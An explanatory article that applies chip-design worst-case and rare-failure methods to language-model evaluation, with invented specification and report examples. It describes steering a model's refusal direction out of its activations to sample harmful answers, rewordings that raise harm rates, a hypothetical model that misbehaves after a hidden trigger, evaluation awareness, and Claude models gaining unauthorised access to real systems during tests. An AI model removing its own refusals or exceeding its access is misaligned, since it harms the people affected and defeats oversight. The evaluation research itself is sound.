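|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | One cup of water in a ratio of sugar to water | 86% | 7% |
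| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | The fraction 2/7 | 82% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 35 hectares | 81% | 11% |

Qwen tended to convert the cup of water into teaspoons, which the question did not require. In one example, gpt-oss calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Kim, Gu and colleagues write on the project's web page that they have no prior explanation for the pattern.

To exploit it, they use the cross-entropy method, which builds the sampling distribution in rounds:

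1. Start with every value of every parameter equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of questions, run the model and keep the questions it fails.
3. Weight each failed question by its original probability divided by its current one.
4. For each parameter, calculate each value's share of the weighted failures.
5. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares, and repeat for ten rounds.

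For the fruit template, suppose 35 hectares accounts for 81% of the weighted failures in every round. Its sampling probability starts at 11%, rises to 18% after one round and reaches about 57% after ten. The evaluator then mixes in some draws from the original distribution to limit the weights, as Owen recommends, and calculates the reweighted failure rate.

The savings varied a great deal. They compare the number of questions needed for equally precise estimates, and each question needs as many answers as there are votes:

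| Model and template | Votes | Failure rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 4 | 0.87% | 1.1-fold |
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 8 | 0.13% | 2.8-fold |
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 16 | 0.095% | 156-fold |
| Qwen, lengths of fish | 16 | 0.061% | 16-fold |
| gpt-oss, lengths of fish | 16 | 0.025% | 3.8-fold |
| Gemini, popcorn | 16 | 2.6% | None |

The 156-fold saving is an outlier, since most of the others were between 1-fold and 17-fold. Kim and colleagues' concentration figures imply that about 99% of Gemini's failures in that case had 35 hectares and about 99% had 43 fruits per hectare. Nearly all of them therefore came from a single multiplication, 35 × 43, which is one of 540 combinations. The method saves less when failures are spread more widely.

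The method can distinguish between models that an ordinary benchmark cannot. On the template about lengths of fish, gpt-oss failed 0.0254% of the time and Qwen 0.0614%. In a test of 1,000 such questions, they would average 0.25 and 0.6 failures, and each would most likely score 100%. Which model fails less often depends on the template. On one about placing objects on trays, gpt-oss failed 0.16% of the time with 16 votes and Qwen did not fail at all.

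Kim and colleagues generated 16 to 40 answers to every question once, stored them, and sampled from the store with replacement for each estimate. This let them check the estimates against a known value, but the store will usually lack a mistake that a model makes once in 1,000 attempts at a question. Building the store also required running every question in the template. An evaluator can do that with 81,000 questions, so the method would be more useful for templates with too many combinations to test in full.

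They also left out the cases with too few failures to study. With eight votes, gpt-oss had no failures on four of the nine templates and Gemini had none on five. For these, Kim and colleagues give a 99% upper limit of 0.00053%, which assumes a million independent draws without a failure, but the store covered only about 100,000 questions per template. The lowest failure rate they measured was 0.017%, or about 1 in 6,000. A "five-nines" model, which is right 99.999% of the time, would fail 17 times less often, so the experiments do not yet show that the method works at that level.

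Suppose a second multiplication also fails, but none of the ten batches includes it. Each round without a failure lowers the sampling probabilities of its values by a tenth. After ten rounds, even with a tenth of the draws coming from the original distribution, the evaluator would draw this multiplication only about a fifth as often as in ordinary sampling. The estimate is still correct on average over many repetitions, because the failure is weighted about five times as heavily when it is drawn. But a single estimate will probably leave it out and still have a narrow error bar. A failure on a question that the template cannot produce will never appear.

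### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Angell and colleagues fix the request and estimate how often the model gives a harmful response to it. They began with 313 harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT, worded plainly with no tricks to get around the model's safety training. First they took each model's single most likely answer, choosing the top token at every step. Then they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at a temperature of 1:

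| Model | Requests with a harmful top answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Measuring very small probabilities requires a very accurate judge, so the judge's errors matter a great deal in the last column. If it wrongly labelled one harmless answer in 50,000 as harmful, about 18% of requests would have at least one mislabelled answer among 10,000, enough to account for all of Olmo's figure. The jump for the Llama models is too large for an error rate that low to explain.

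To avoid sampling 10,000 answers, Angell and colleagues make a version of the model that refuses less often:

1. They run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and record its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads.
2. They subtract the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. The difference is a direction in the activations that goes with refusing.
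3. They remove part of that direction while the model writes, which makes it more likely to comply.
4. They sample responses from this unsafe version and have the judge label each one.
5. They weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version, as in any importance sampling.

Suppose the original model complies once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version complies half the time. If harmful responses have an average weight of 0.0002, the estimated rate for the original model is 0.5 × 0.0002, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, an evaluator would have a 5% chance of seeing at least one harmful response.

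Long responses make the weights unstable. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so if the unsafe version makes each of 100 tokens 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 130 times more likely. Angell and colleagues limit this by mixing the two models' probabilities at every token. They can also switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, so that later tokens no longer affect the weight. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point with the cross-entropy method.

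The resulting estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses. This reduction is far smaller than the thousands-fold reduction for the six-transistor memory cell, but those failures were much rarer and involved only six variables. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the comparison with ordinary sampling is rough, because 10,000 ordinary samples contain only one harmful response on average. The method also worked for milder faults, such as how often a model invented facts when asked about things like the mating habits of the nonexistent "Pacific Tree Octopus".

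A harmful response that the unsafe version rarely writes can distort the estimate. Mixing in the original model at every token keeps such a response possible, but it limits the distortion less than in Kim's method, where the mixture applies to whole questions. If half of each token's probability comes from the original model, each token can up to double the response's weight, so the weight can reach about a million after 20 tokens. Most sets of samples would miss the response and give too low an estimate, while the occasional set that included it would give one far too high.

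Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, explain why an evaluator may not notice that the samples miss part of the failure region. In their toy example, the sampling distribution concentrates on one side of the region. Most batches contain nothing from the other side, so the weights look even and the evaluator greatly underestimates how much they vary. They warn that the observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". Owen's example with two failure regions had the same problem.

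The paper's own method retrains a copy of the model to produce the failure more often, with a penalty for straying too far from the original. It doesn't need examples of the failure, but it needs a related signal to train on. If the failure is an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes a database, the signal could be the probability of the delete command. The signal can cover more than the failure, since the evaluator still checks every sample against the failure's exact definition, but it must not be too narrow, because the training would then neglect the cases it leaves out.

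Yang and colleagues tested this on more than 300 rare events whose probabilities they could check independently, some as low as one in a billion. The easiest events to verify were appearances of certain tokens. For those rarer than 1 in 10 million, the efficiency gain averaged over 800-fold, including training. On GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters), they used 128 samples per estimate for these events, and the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not from two in a million. The largest model they tested had 2.6 billion parameters.

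Other methods avoid building an unsafe model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and periodically shifts effort to the partly written responses that seem most likely to end in failure, judging by the model's activations. It would presumably spend little effort on failures that look ordinary at first. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which describes the field as "still in its infancy", uses a method that moves step by step from one response to a slightly different one. That method found no events with verified probabilities below about 1 in 100,000 when Yang and colleagues tested it on them.

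### From one request to many

An accurate estimate for one wording of a request may not hold for another. Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 to reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. For Phi-4, one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated harm probability of about one in a million, but the estimate for its worst rewording was 19%.

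The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the researchers checked by ordinary sampling. They ran 100 requests 100 times each in the original wording and again in the wording with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Wording therefore does affect the failure rate, and even a very precise estimate for one wording may not hold for others.

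They then used the estimates to predict the worst request in a new set. If F(τ) is the share of tested requests whose harm probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

If 1% of the tested requests exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new requests will exceed it is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The predictions were accurate when Angell and colleagues tested 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and predicted the results for the other 70%. The split was random, so nearly every request had rewordings in both groups. The result is therefore better evidence that the method works for new wordings of familiar requests than for new kinds of request.

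If no tested request exceeds τ, F(τ) is 1, so this formula gives zero chance that any new request will exceed τ, however many arrive.

### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest requests

Jones and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, use extreme value theory to try to predict failures on requests worse than any they tested. Wang and colleagues used the same theory to extrapolate from the worst memory cells. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. This is more informative than a pass or fail result, because a request that never produced the behaviour in testing may have a probability of one in a million or one in 100.

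The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each request in the test.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to rarer requests, such as the top 1 in 100,000.

The line assumes that the highest scores behave like the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that the maximum of a large sample approaches under broad conditions. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is two-thirds:

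| Requests | Worst elicitation probability | As a percentage | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 10^−4 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.67 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.78 | 1.7% | Forecast |

The forecast also gives an aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n requests produces the behaviour when the model answers each request once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

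A deployment can be likely to produce at least one failure even when each request is very unlikely to cause one. For example, if 100,000 requests each independently have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a bell curve fitted to all the scores. A bell curve similarly underestimated the tail of STMicroelectronics' storage circuit.

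The average error across all the settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which is much larger than one would expect from these percentages. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger tests reduced the typical error, from a factor of about 100 with 100 requests to about 20 with 1,000.

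Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one specific sentence containing the dangerous information, because that chance can be calculated from the model's token probabilities in a single pass. Rewordings of the same information did not count. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers per request and checked them for a key term. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, and they were right 75% of the time about whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a way to estimate such probabilities with less compute, and Angell and colleagues later provided such a method.

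Jones and colleagues assume that the test and the deployment draw requests from the same source, and they didn't test what happens when the source changes. Their forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, while a forecast from 1,000 requests to a billion would have to reach six.

Even when the source of requests stays the same, the method can miss a rare group that behaves differently from the rest. Suppose one request in 50,000 uses an unusual format that makes the model comply 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 requests has a 2% chance of including one. The ten highest scores will almost always come from ordinary requests, and in the example above the forecast for 100,000 requests would be 1.7%. A deployment of that size would contain two of the unusual requests on average, so the true worst probability would usually be 90%. Fitting the line more precisely would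 not help, because the test contains no information about the unusual group.

### Searching inputs and reading activations

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, studied failures so rare that even a search might not find an example. They used very small models, with one, two or four layers, and set the temperature to 0 so that each input always gave the same output. The inputs were random strings of eight types, such as English words or pieces of computer code. They counted an input as a failure if it made the model choose one particular next token.

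The target tokens had true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and one in a billion, measured from about 4.3 billion runs per model and input type. Each method was then limited to about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of the targets even once.

Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the target and then reweight those inputs. The simpler method treats each position in the input separately. It estimates how much each possible token would raise the target's score and makes the helpful tokens more common. The other method changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours high scores, so it can also find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

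The other two methods never need to see the target. One collects the model's final activations on random inputs and splits each into two parts, the first along a direction that favours the target and the second containing everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many combinations would produce the target. Suppose three inputs give these contributions to the target's score, and the target needs more than 8:

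| Input | First part | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

No input reaches 8, but the first part of input 3 and the second part of input 1 add up to 9. That is one of nine possible combinations, so the estimate is 1 in 9. With 65,000 inputs, there are over 4 billion combinations. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, so the estimate is too high if a large first part never occurs with a large second part in the real model.

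The last method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and extrapolates. This is the bell-curve shortcut from chip design, and it did little better than guessing the same probability for every target. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the work, Hilton (2025) says this was because the bulk of the distribution did not predict the tail well.

On average, both search methods beat the recombination method, which beat the bell curve. The simpler search did better than the random walk on the smaller models and worse on the larger ones. But before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. An evaluator facing a real unknown failure would not have those probabilities.

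*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without the adjustment. The search methods often returned zero for the rarest targets because they found no input that produced them. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest targets.

Another method tested, multilevel splitting, replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes slightly altered copies of them and repeats with a stricter limit. If a tenth of the activations pass each of eight levels, the estimated probability is 0.1^8, or 1 in 100 million. The method needs a model of how activations vary to alter the copies realistically. When the tail of that model's distribution was wrong, some estimates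 were far too low.

Splitting generally did better than the recombination method when Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. The recombination method did better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

A search that finds no failing input gives an estimated failure probability of zero, even though failure may still be possible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. Methods that use a model's activations could in principle handle such cases, because they can assign a positive probability to a failure that appeared in no sample.

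Hilton describes a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. An evaluator might never write documents convincing enough to trigger the change. But suppose the bad behaviour requires three internal components to be active together. If each is active for one input in 1,000, and they activate independently, an evaluator could examine the components and estimate the probability of bad behaviour at one in a billion without finding an input that triggers it. The evaluator would still need test inputs varied enough to activate each component separately.

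No method can yet estimate the probability of a realistic failure that is too rare to observe. These experiments used inputs made of independently chosen tokens and outputs of a single token, whereas harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens or a series of actions. Hilton's team has since turned to theory on simpler networks with random weights, and is working on a conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the network's structure can do at least as well.

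## Margins and release decisions: what a worst-case report would contain

At sign-off, chip designers use thousands of simulation results to decide whether to manufacture a chip. By then they have written down the specification and the operating range, the set of voltages, temperatures and manufacturing variations the chip must tolerate. They test somewhat beyond that range. *Worst-Case Design and Margin for Embedded SRAM* (Aitken and Idgunji, 2007) defines the margin as the difference between the range tested and the operating range. A memory that must run on 0.9 to 1.1 volts and still works at 0.85 and 1.15 has a margin of 0.05 volts at each end. If a design fails within the tested range, designers can change the circuit, promise customers a narrower range or accept a lower yield.

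### How much margin a memory needs

Random variation has no fixed end, so designers have to decide how many sigmas to cover. Suppose they check that a memory still works when one of its cells is 3 sigma weaker than average. On a bell curve, 99.865% of cells are at least that strong. But a memory has many cells, and if they vary independently, the chance that all N of them are within a margin of S sigmas is

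P(N, S) = Φ(S)^N.

Here Φ(S) is the share of a bell curve that lies below S. Aitken and Idgunji work out the result for a 3-sigma margin:

| Copies | All within the margin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.865% |
| 2 | 99.73% |
| 10 | 98.7% |
| 100 | 87.3% |
| 1,000 | 25.9% |

With 1,000 cells, about three memories in four contain at least one cell weaker than any the designers checked. Some of those cells will still work, so the yield is at least 25.9%.

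Designers can also start from the probability p they want and solve for the margin:

S = Φ⁻¹(p^(1/N))

For all 1,024 cells to be within the margin 99.9% of the time, each cell's chance of falling outside it must be only about one in a million. That takes a margin of 4.76 sigma, compared with 3.09 for a single cell. Failures have to be about a thousand times rarer, but the margin grows by only 54% because the tail of a bell curve falls so steeply. By Pelgrom's law, designers could gain that much by giving the transistors about 2.4 times the area. The calculation depends on the shape of the tail, and Aitken and Idgunji had to adjust their figures for cells more than about 3 sigma below the mean, where the bell curve fitted less well.

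They also consider what happens when two parts vary. A sense amplifier is the circuit that reads a column of cells, and a memory might have 512 of them with 1,024 cells each. The weakest cell is unlikely to be connected to the weakest amplifier, so requiring a design to survive both together makes it stronger than it needs to be. In their example, a typical cell gives the amplifier a 100-millivolt signal and a cell that is 3 sigma weak gives 70, so each sigma of weakness reduces the signal by 10 millivolts. Designers can add the cell's shortfall to the amplifier's error and set one margin for the total. The single margin covered 99.9% of the worst-case combinations, compared with 99.8% for separate 5-sigma margins, and was easier for the design to meet.

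The target for each memory also depends on how many memories the chip has. If each memory is within its margin 99.9% of the time, a chip with 50 memories has all of them within margin 95% of the time, but a chip with 1,000 does so only 37% of the time. To raise that 37% to 99%, each memory must be within its margin 99.999% of the time.

### From memory cells to requests

The same formula applies to a language model if its failures are independent. A model that is right 99.865% of the time has a 25.9% chance of getting through 1,000 requests without a mistake. To have a 99.9% chance of getting through a million, it can fail only about once in a billion requests.

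For a memory cell, a failure rate of one in a billion corresponds to 6 sigma, and a designer can simulate a cell that is exactly that weak. Requests to an AI system have no scale of difficulty on which failure begins at a known point, so an evaluator can't write one that is 6 sigma harder than average. Showing a failure rate that low by ordinary sampling would take about 3 billion runs without a failure, and the shortcuts for estimating rare failures do not yet reach that level for realistic behaviour.

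A wrong answer from an AI system usually leaves its other answers intact, unlike a dead cell, which can ruin a whole memory chip. For most AI products, the expected number of failures, N × p, is therefore a more useful target than the probability of no failures. That stricter target suits irreversible harm, such as a deleted database.

A model's errors are correlated, which weakens the parallel further. Suppose a model handles a million requests a day and fails on one in 100,000 on average. If the failures are independent, it will have about ten a day, and a day without any will come about once in 22,000 days. Suppose instead that all the failures come from a serving fault that occurs on one day in 1,000 and spoils 1% of that day's answers. The average failure rate is the same, but out of every 1,000 days, on average, 999 have no failures and one has 10,000.

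Chips have shared causes of failure too. Aitken and Idgunji treat a slow or fast chip as a shift in the average for all its cells, and apply the formula for N copies only to the random variation around that average. An evaluator could similarly test each host, prompt template and software version separately, and assume independence only for what varies within each one. Even then, similar requests may fail together because they all go through the same weights. Every copy of a model also has the same weaknesses, so discarding a copy doesn't help the way discarding a weak chip does, though a single fix to the model can reach them all.

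### What the specification and margin would be

Safety tests already inform decisions about whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards it needs, according to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). It also explains that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means that it scored better on a set of tests. This only compares the two models with each other, and both could still miss a fixed limit.

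The right limit depends on the job. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the group that studied agent reliability, notes that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. The comment also recommends that evaluators report how severe failures are, since rare catastrophic failures may be less acceptable than frequent harmless ones. A specification therefore needs separate limits for different kinds of failure.

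Take an invented agent that answers customers' questions for a shop and can issue refunds. The shop expects 100,000 requests a month and could tolerate ten refunds to the wrong customer, which gives a limit of 1 in 10,000. Its full specification might be:

- The agent handles at least 85% of requests correctly in setups that account for at least 95% of use.
- It handles at least 80% correctly in every setup tested.
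- It refunds the wrong customer in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests.

If the worst setup scores 83%, the agent has a margin of 3 percentage points above the 80% limit. But the 95% confidence interval for that score on 500 requests is about 80% to 86%, so most of the margin could be due to chance.

The evaluator can also build margin into the test conditions. If 1% of the shop's logged tool calls failed, the evaluator can test with a 3% failure rate. This works only when a harsher setting reliably makes the task harder, as more tool faults or less memory usually do. Raising the sampling temperature would not reliably add margin, since one model in Broadwater's safety tests failed most often at temperature zero.

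### What an operator can trade for margin

An operator can often meet a specification without changing the model. Suppose a model gets 200 of 10,000 requests wrong. If it declines the 500 requests it is least sure of, and half the errors are among them, the error rate on the rest falls from 2% to

100/9,500 ≈ 1.05%.

Declining these requests would deny 400 customers a correct answer. It would lower the error rate only if the model can identify when it is likely to be wrong, and researchers at Princeton University found that most agents cannot. If the model declined 500 requests at random, it would withhold about 490 correct answers and the error rate would stay at 2%.

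Human review can reduce errors more. A reviewer who catches 90% of them reduces a 2% error rate to 0.2%, but checking 10,000 answers at a minute each takes 167 hours. Operators can reserve review for actions that are hard to reverse. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes agents that run read-only searches with few checks but need further verification or a person's approval before they make a payment or change important data.

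An operator can also use more computation by running the model several times and taking a majority vote. If each run is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, at least two of three runs are wrong only 2.8% of the time. Voting does not help if the runs all make the same mistake, as with the one multiplication that Gemini kept getting wrong in the tests by Kim, Gu and colleagues.

Narrowing the permitted use is often the simplest option. A shop that fixes the host and the sampling temperature has fewer conditions to test. It can also allow an agent to answer questions but not issue refunds. Chip manufacturers do something similar when they sell a slow processor at a lower rated speed.

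### Choosing which combinations to run

Suppose the evaluator wants to test the shop's agent with 10 wordings of each request, 3 sampling temperatures, 4 providers that host the model and 5 tool setups. The full grid has

10 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 600 combinations.

Testing 500 requests for each combination would take 300,000 runs. At an assumed 10 cents per run, that would cost $30,000, and doing each run five times would cost $150,000.

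Chip designers cut such grids by dropping corners that others dominate, but wordings and providers have no order that would justify this. Software testers often use pairwise testing, in which every pair of settings appears together in at least one test. For three conditions with two values each, four tests are enough instead of eight. Here is such a set for the earlier example of a signal delayed by slow transistors, low voltage and heat:

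| Transistors | Voltage | Temperature | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Nominal | Nominal | 1,000 ps |
| Typical | Low | High | 1,155 ps |
| Slow | Nominal | High | 1,208 ps |
| Slow | Low | Nominal | 1,265 ps |

If the limit is 1,300 picoseconds, the circuit passes all four tests but fails when all three conditions are at their extremes, where the delay is 1,328 picoseconds. Pairwise testing can therefore miss the corner that a chip designer would check first.

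For the shop's agent, the 10 wordings and 5 tool setups form 50 pairs. Each combination contains only one of them, so the evaluator needs at least 50 combinations. Fifty are also enough:

1. Number the wordings w from 0 to 9 and the tool setups t from 0 to 4, and use each of the 50 pairs once.
2. Choose the provider from the remainder when w + t is divided by 5.
3. Choose the sampling temperature from the remainder when w + 2t is divided by 5.
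4. There are five possible remainders but only four providers and three temperatures, so assign the spare remainders to any of them.

This takes 25,000 runs, a twelfth of the full grid, but it leaves most three-way combinations of settings untested. There are 530 of these triples, and the 50 configurations tested can include at most 200. If a fault appears only with a particular wording, temperature and provider, it could be in any of 120 triples, and the evaluator tests at most 50 of them. Such faults are plausible, since Romanou and colleagues found pairs of prompt changes that did far more damage than any single change, and the same could be true of groups of three.

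Pairwise testing also can't estimate typical performance, since it may test a rarely used provider as often as the most popular one. For that, the evaluator can draw combinations at random from usage logs. If more than 5% of use took place in setups below some score, the chance that 59 random draws would miss all of them is less than

0.95^59 ≈ 4.8%.

With another 29,500 runs, the evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that at least 95% of use scores no lower than the lowest of the 59.

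### A one-page report

A report for the shop's agent could fit on one page. All the results below are invented:

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| System and use | Support agent, version 3, for English-language chat, with permission to issue refunds |
| Conditions tested | 10 wordings from real customers; temperatures 0, 0.5 and 1; 4 providers; 5 tool setups (normal, slow, 3% of calls failing, renamed data fields, minimum memory) |
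| Nominal score | 94% correct on 500 requests (95% interval: 92% to 96%) |
| Low percentile | At least 87% correct in 95% of use, with 95% confidence, from 59 setups drawn from logs |
| Worst result found | 81% in 50 pairwise combinations; 83% when repeated on 500 new requests |
| Where it occurred | Wording 7, temperature 1, provider C, slow tools |
| Refunds to the wrong customer | None in 3,000 separate requests; failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence |
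| Total runs | 58,500 |
| Not covered | Other languages, long conversations, lasting tool outages, deliberate attacks, effect of the model recognising a test |
| Decision | Release for questions; staff must approve every refund |

The agent meets the first limit with a margin of 2 points and the second with 1 point, or 3 on the repeat. The evaluator repeats the worst setup on new requests because the lowest of 50 scores is partly bad luck. Naming the setup lets the shop investigate provider C and lets another evaluator rerun that exact setup.

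The percentile applies to the 500 requests in the test. A different set could raise or lower all the scores together, so a careful evaluator would repeat the calculation on a second set before relying on a 2-point margin.

The agent made no wrong refunds, but it has not met the third limit. Most of the 58,500 runs repeat the same 500 requests, so the evaluator bases the estimate on 3,000 different requests, each run in a setup drawn from the logs. With no failures in those 3,000, the rule of three gives an upper bound of only 1 in 1,000. Showing 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 different requests without a failure. Until then, the shop can make up the difference by having staff review refunds. If they catch at least 90% of the wrong ones, the upper bound falls to 1 in 10,000, which only just meets the specification. The shop would need to measure how many they catch, for example by adding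 some deliberate mistakes.

The whole test costs about $5,850 at 10 cents per run, less than a fifth as much as the full grid. The full grid would test every combination of three or four settings, but it would use the same 500 requests and so add little evidence about rare refund errors.

### What current guidance asks for

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2 in January 2026. This draft from the US standards agency offers voluntary advice to people who test AI models. According to a comment from Princeton University, the draft describes measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice and discusses how sensitive models are to prompts. It also warns that a statistical analysis may not account for variation in prompt format or the task's environment.

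Beyond a warning, the Princeton researchers want reports to include the change in score under deliberate perturbations, the variation between runs of each task, the worst outcomes and the spread of severity. They also want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, whereas the draft mainly treats the number of runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

A later NIST publication, AI 800-3, deals with the choice of benchmark questions. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes it, distinguishes accuracy on those questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider set needs a wider error bar, and two models can differ clearly on the benchmark but not on the wider set. NIST also fits a statistical model that separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on both logic problems and word problems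 about tables, but their answers to individual questions were more consistent on the table problems. Generalizing to new questions does not by itself cover new operating conditions, but an evaluator could extend this kind of statistical model to include different wordings and providers.

The UK AI Security Institute belongs to an international network of ten members that also includes the United States and the European Union. AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents the network's first guidance document, completed in July. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) covers several parts of the one-page report:

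| Part of the one-page report | The network's guidance |
|---|---|
| Conditions tested | Record the prompt template, sampling settings, provider and model version; no set list of conditions to vary |
| Nominal score | Run several trials per question and report the uncertainty |
| Low percentile and worst result | Consider worst-case statistics for risk assessment; no method given |
| Upper bound on rare failures | No specific method |
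| Conditions not covered | State the scope and what it excludes |
| Release decision | Outside the document's scope |

The document mainly covers tests of what a model can do, and leaves tests of agents and harmful tendencies to other guidance. Much of its advice is on finding prompts and settings that bring out a model's abilities. For a dangerous ability, such as helping with cyberattacks, the highest score is the worst case. A model that fails under nine wordings and succeeds under the tenth has the ability, but an average score would hide this. A worst-case report must therefore state whether high or low results are bad for each measurement, just as chip designers check for signals that arrive too early as well as too late.

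The network also recommends choosing prompts on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. The same rule applies to a search for the worst wording.

The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains that its staff most often report average pass rates, which can hide important details when used alone. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes the institute's aim as helping to establish good practice that could later inform formal standards. The institute is not trying to impose requirements on developers.

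A standard closer to the chip methods may come from ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies. The contents of their draft standard 24029-3 include the specification of expected behaviour, drops in performance, responses to a chosen perturbation and statistical reliability engineering. NIST's most recent draft concerns a different measurement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), open for comment until 22 February 2027, deals with uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a task. (SI stands for super intelligence.)

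### What developers publish

Some developers publish far more than one page about a model's risks, but in a different form. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds its argument from numbered claims, including that the company's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". It supports these claims with evidence from tests, training and monitoring, then gives an overall assessment of the risk. Its limitations section includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

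A written argument about risk can cover dangers that a sweep of prompts and settings would not reveal, such as a model that hides its abilities. But a risk described only as "unlikely" is hard to check against a limit of 1 in 10,000, and readers cannot tell how much margin remains. A company could publish both, using the written argument for the overall risk and a sweep for the parts it can measure repeatedly.

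Published figures can also omit the number that a release decision depends on. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found strong signs of evaluation awareness in 43% of the transcripts from one set of tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that the company published little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A chip report with the same gap would state how often the supply voltage drops but not the delay at the lower voltage.

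Moonshot's published table of companies that host its K2 model is closer to the numerical part of the one-page report. It compares each host's scores with a stated pass mark, but it covers only differences between hosts.

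## Conditions missing from the sweep, adversaries and models that recognise tests

In the one-page report for the shop, the evaluator lists what the tests left out, such as long conversations and lasting outages, but can include only the gaps they have thought of. The first premise, that evaluators can list the conditions that vary in use, fails when nobody thinks of an important condition.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents of this kind. During tests of their hacking ability, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. A sweep of wordings, temperatures and tool faults would not have included this condition, because the evaluators believed there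 was no connection.

### Spec bugs

Yoav Hollander, an engineer who has spent decades testing chips and self-driving cars, calls it a spec bug when a specification omits a situation because nobody thought of it. In one real case, a delivery robot stopped and blocked a wheelchair user from getting off a road crossing. The robot broke no rule, because nobody had written that a robot standing still can be unsafe.

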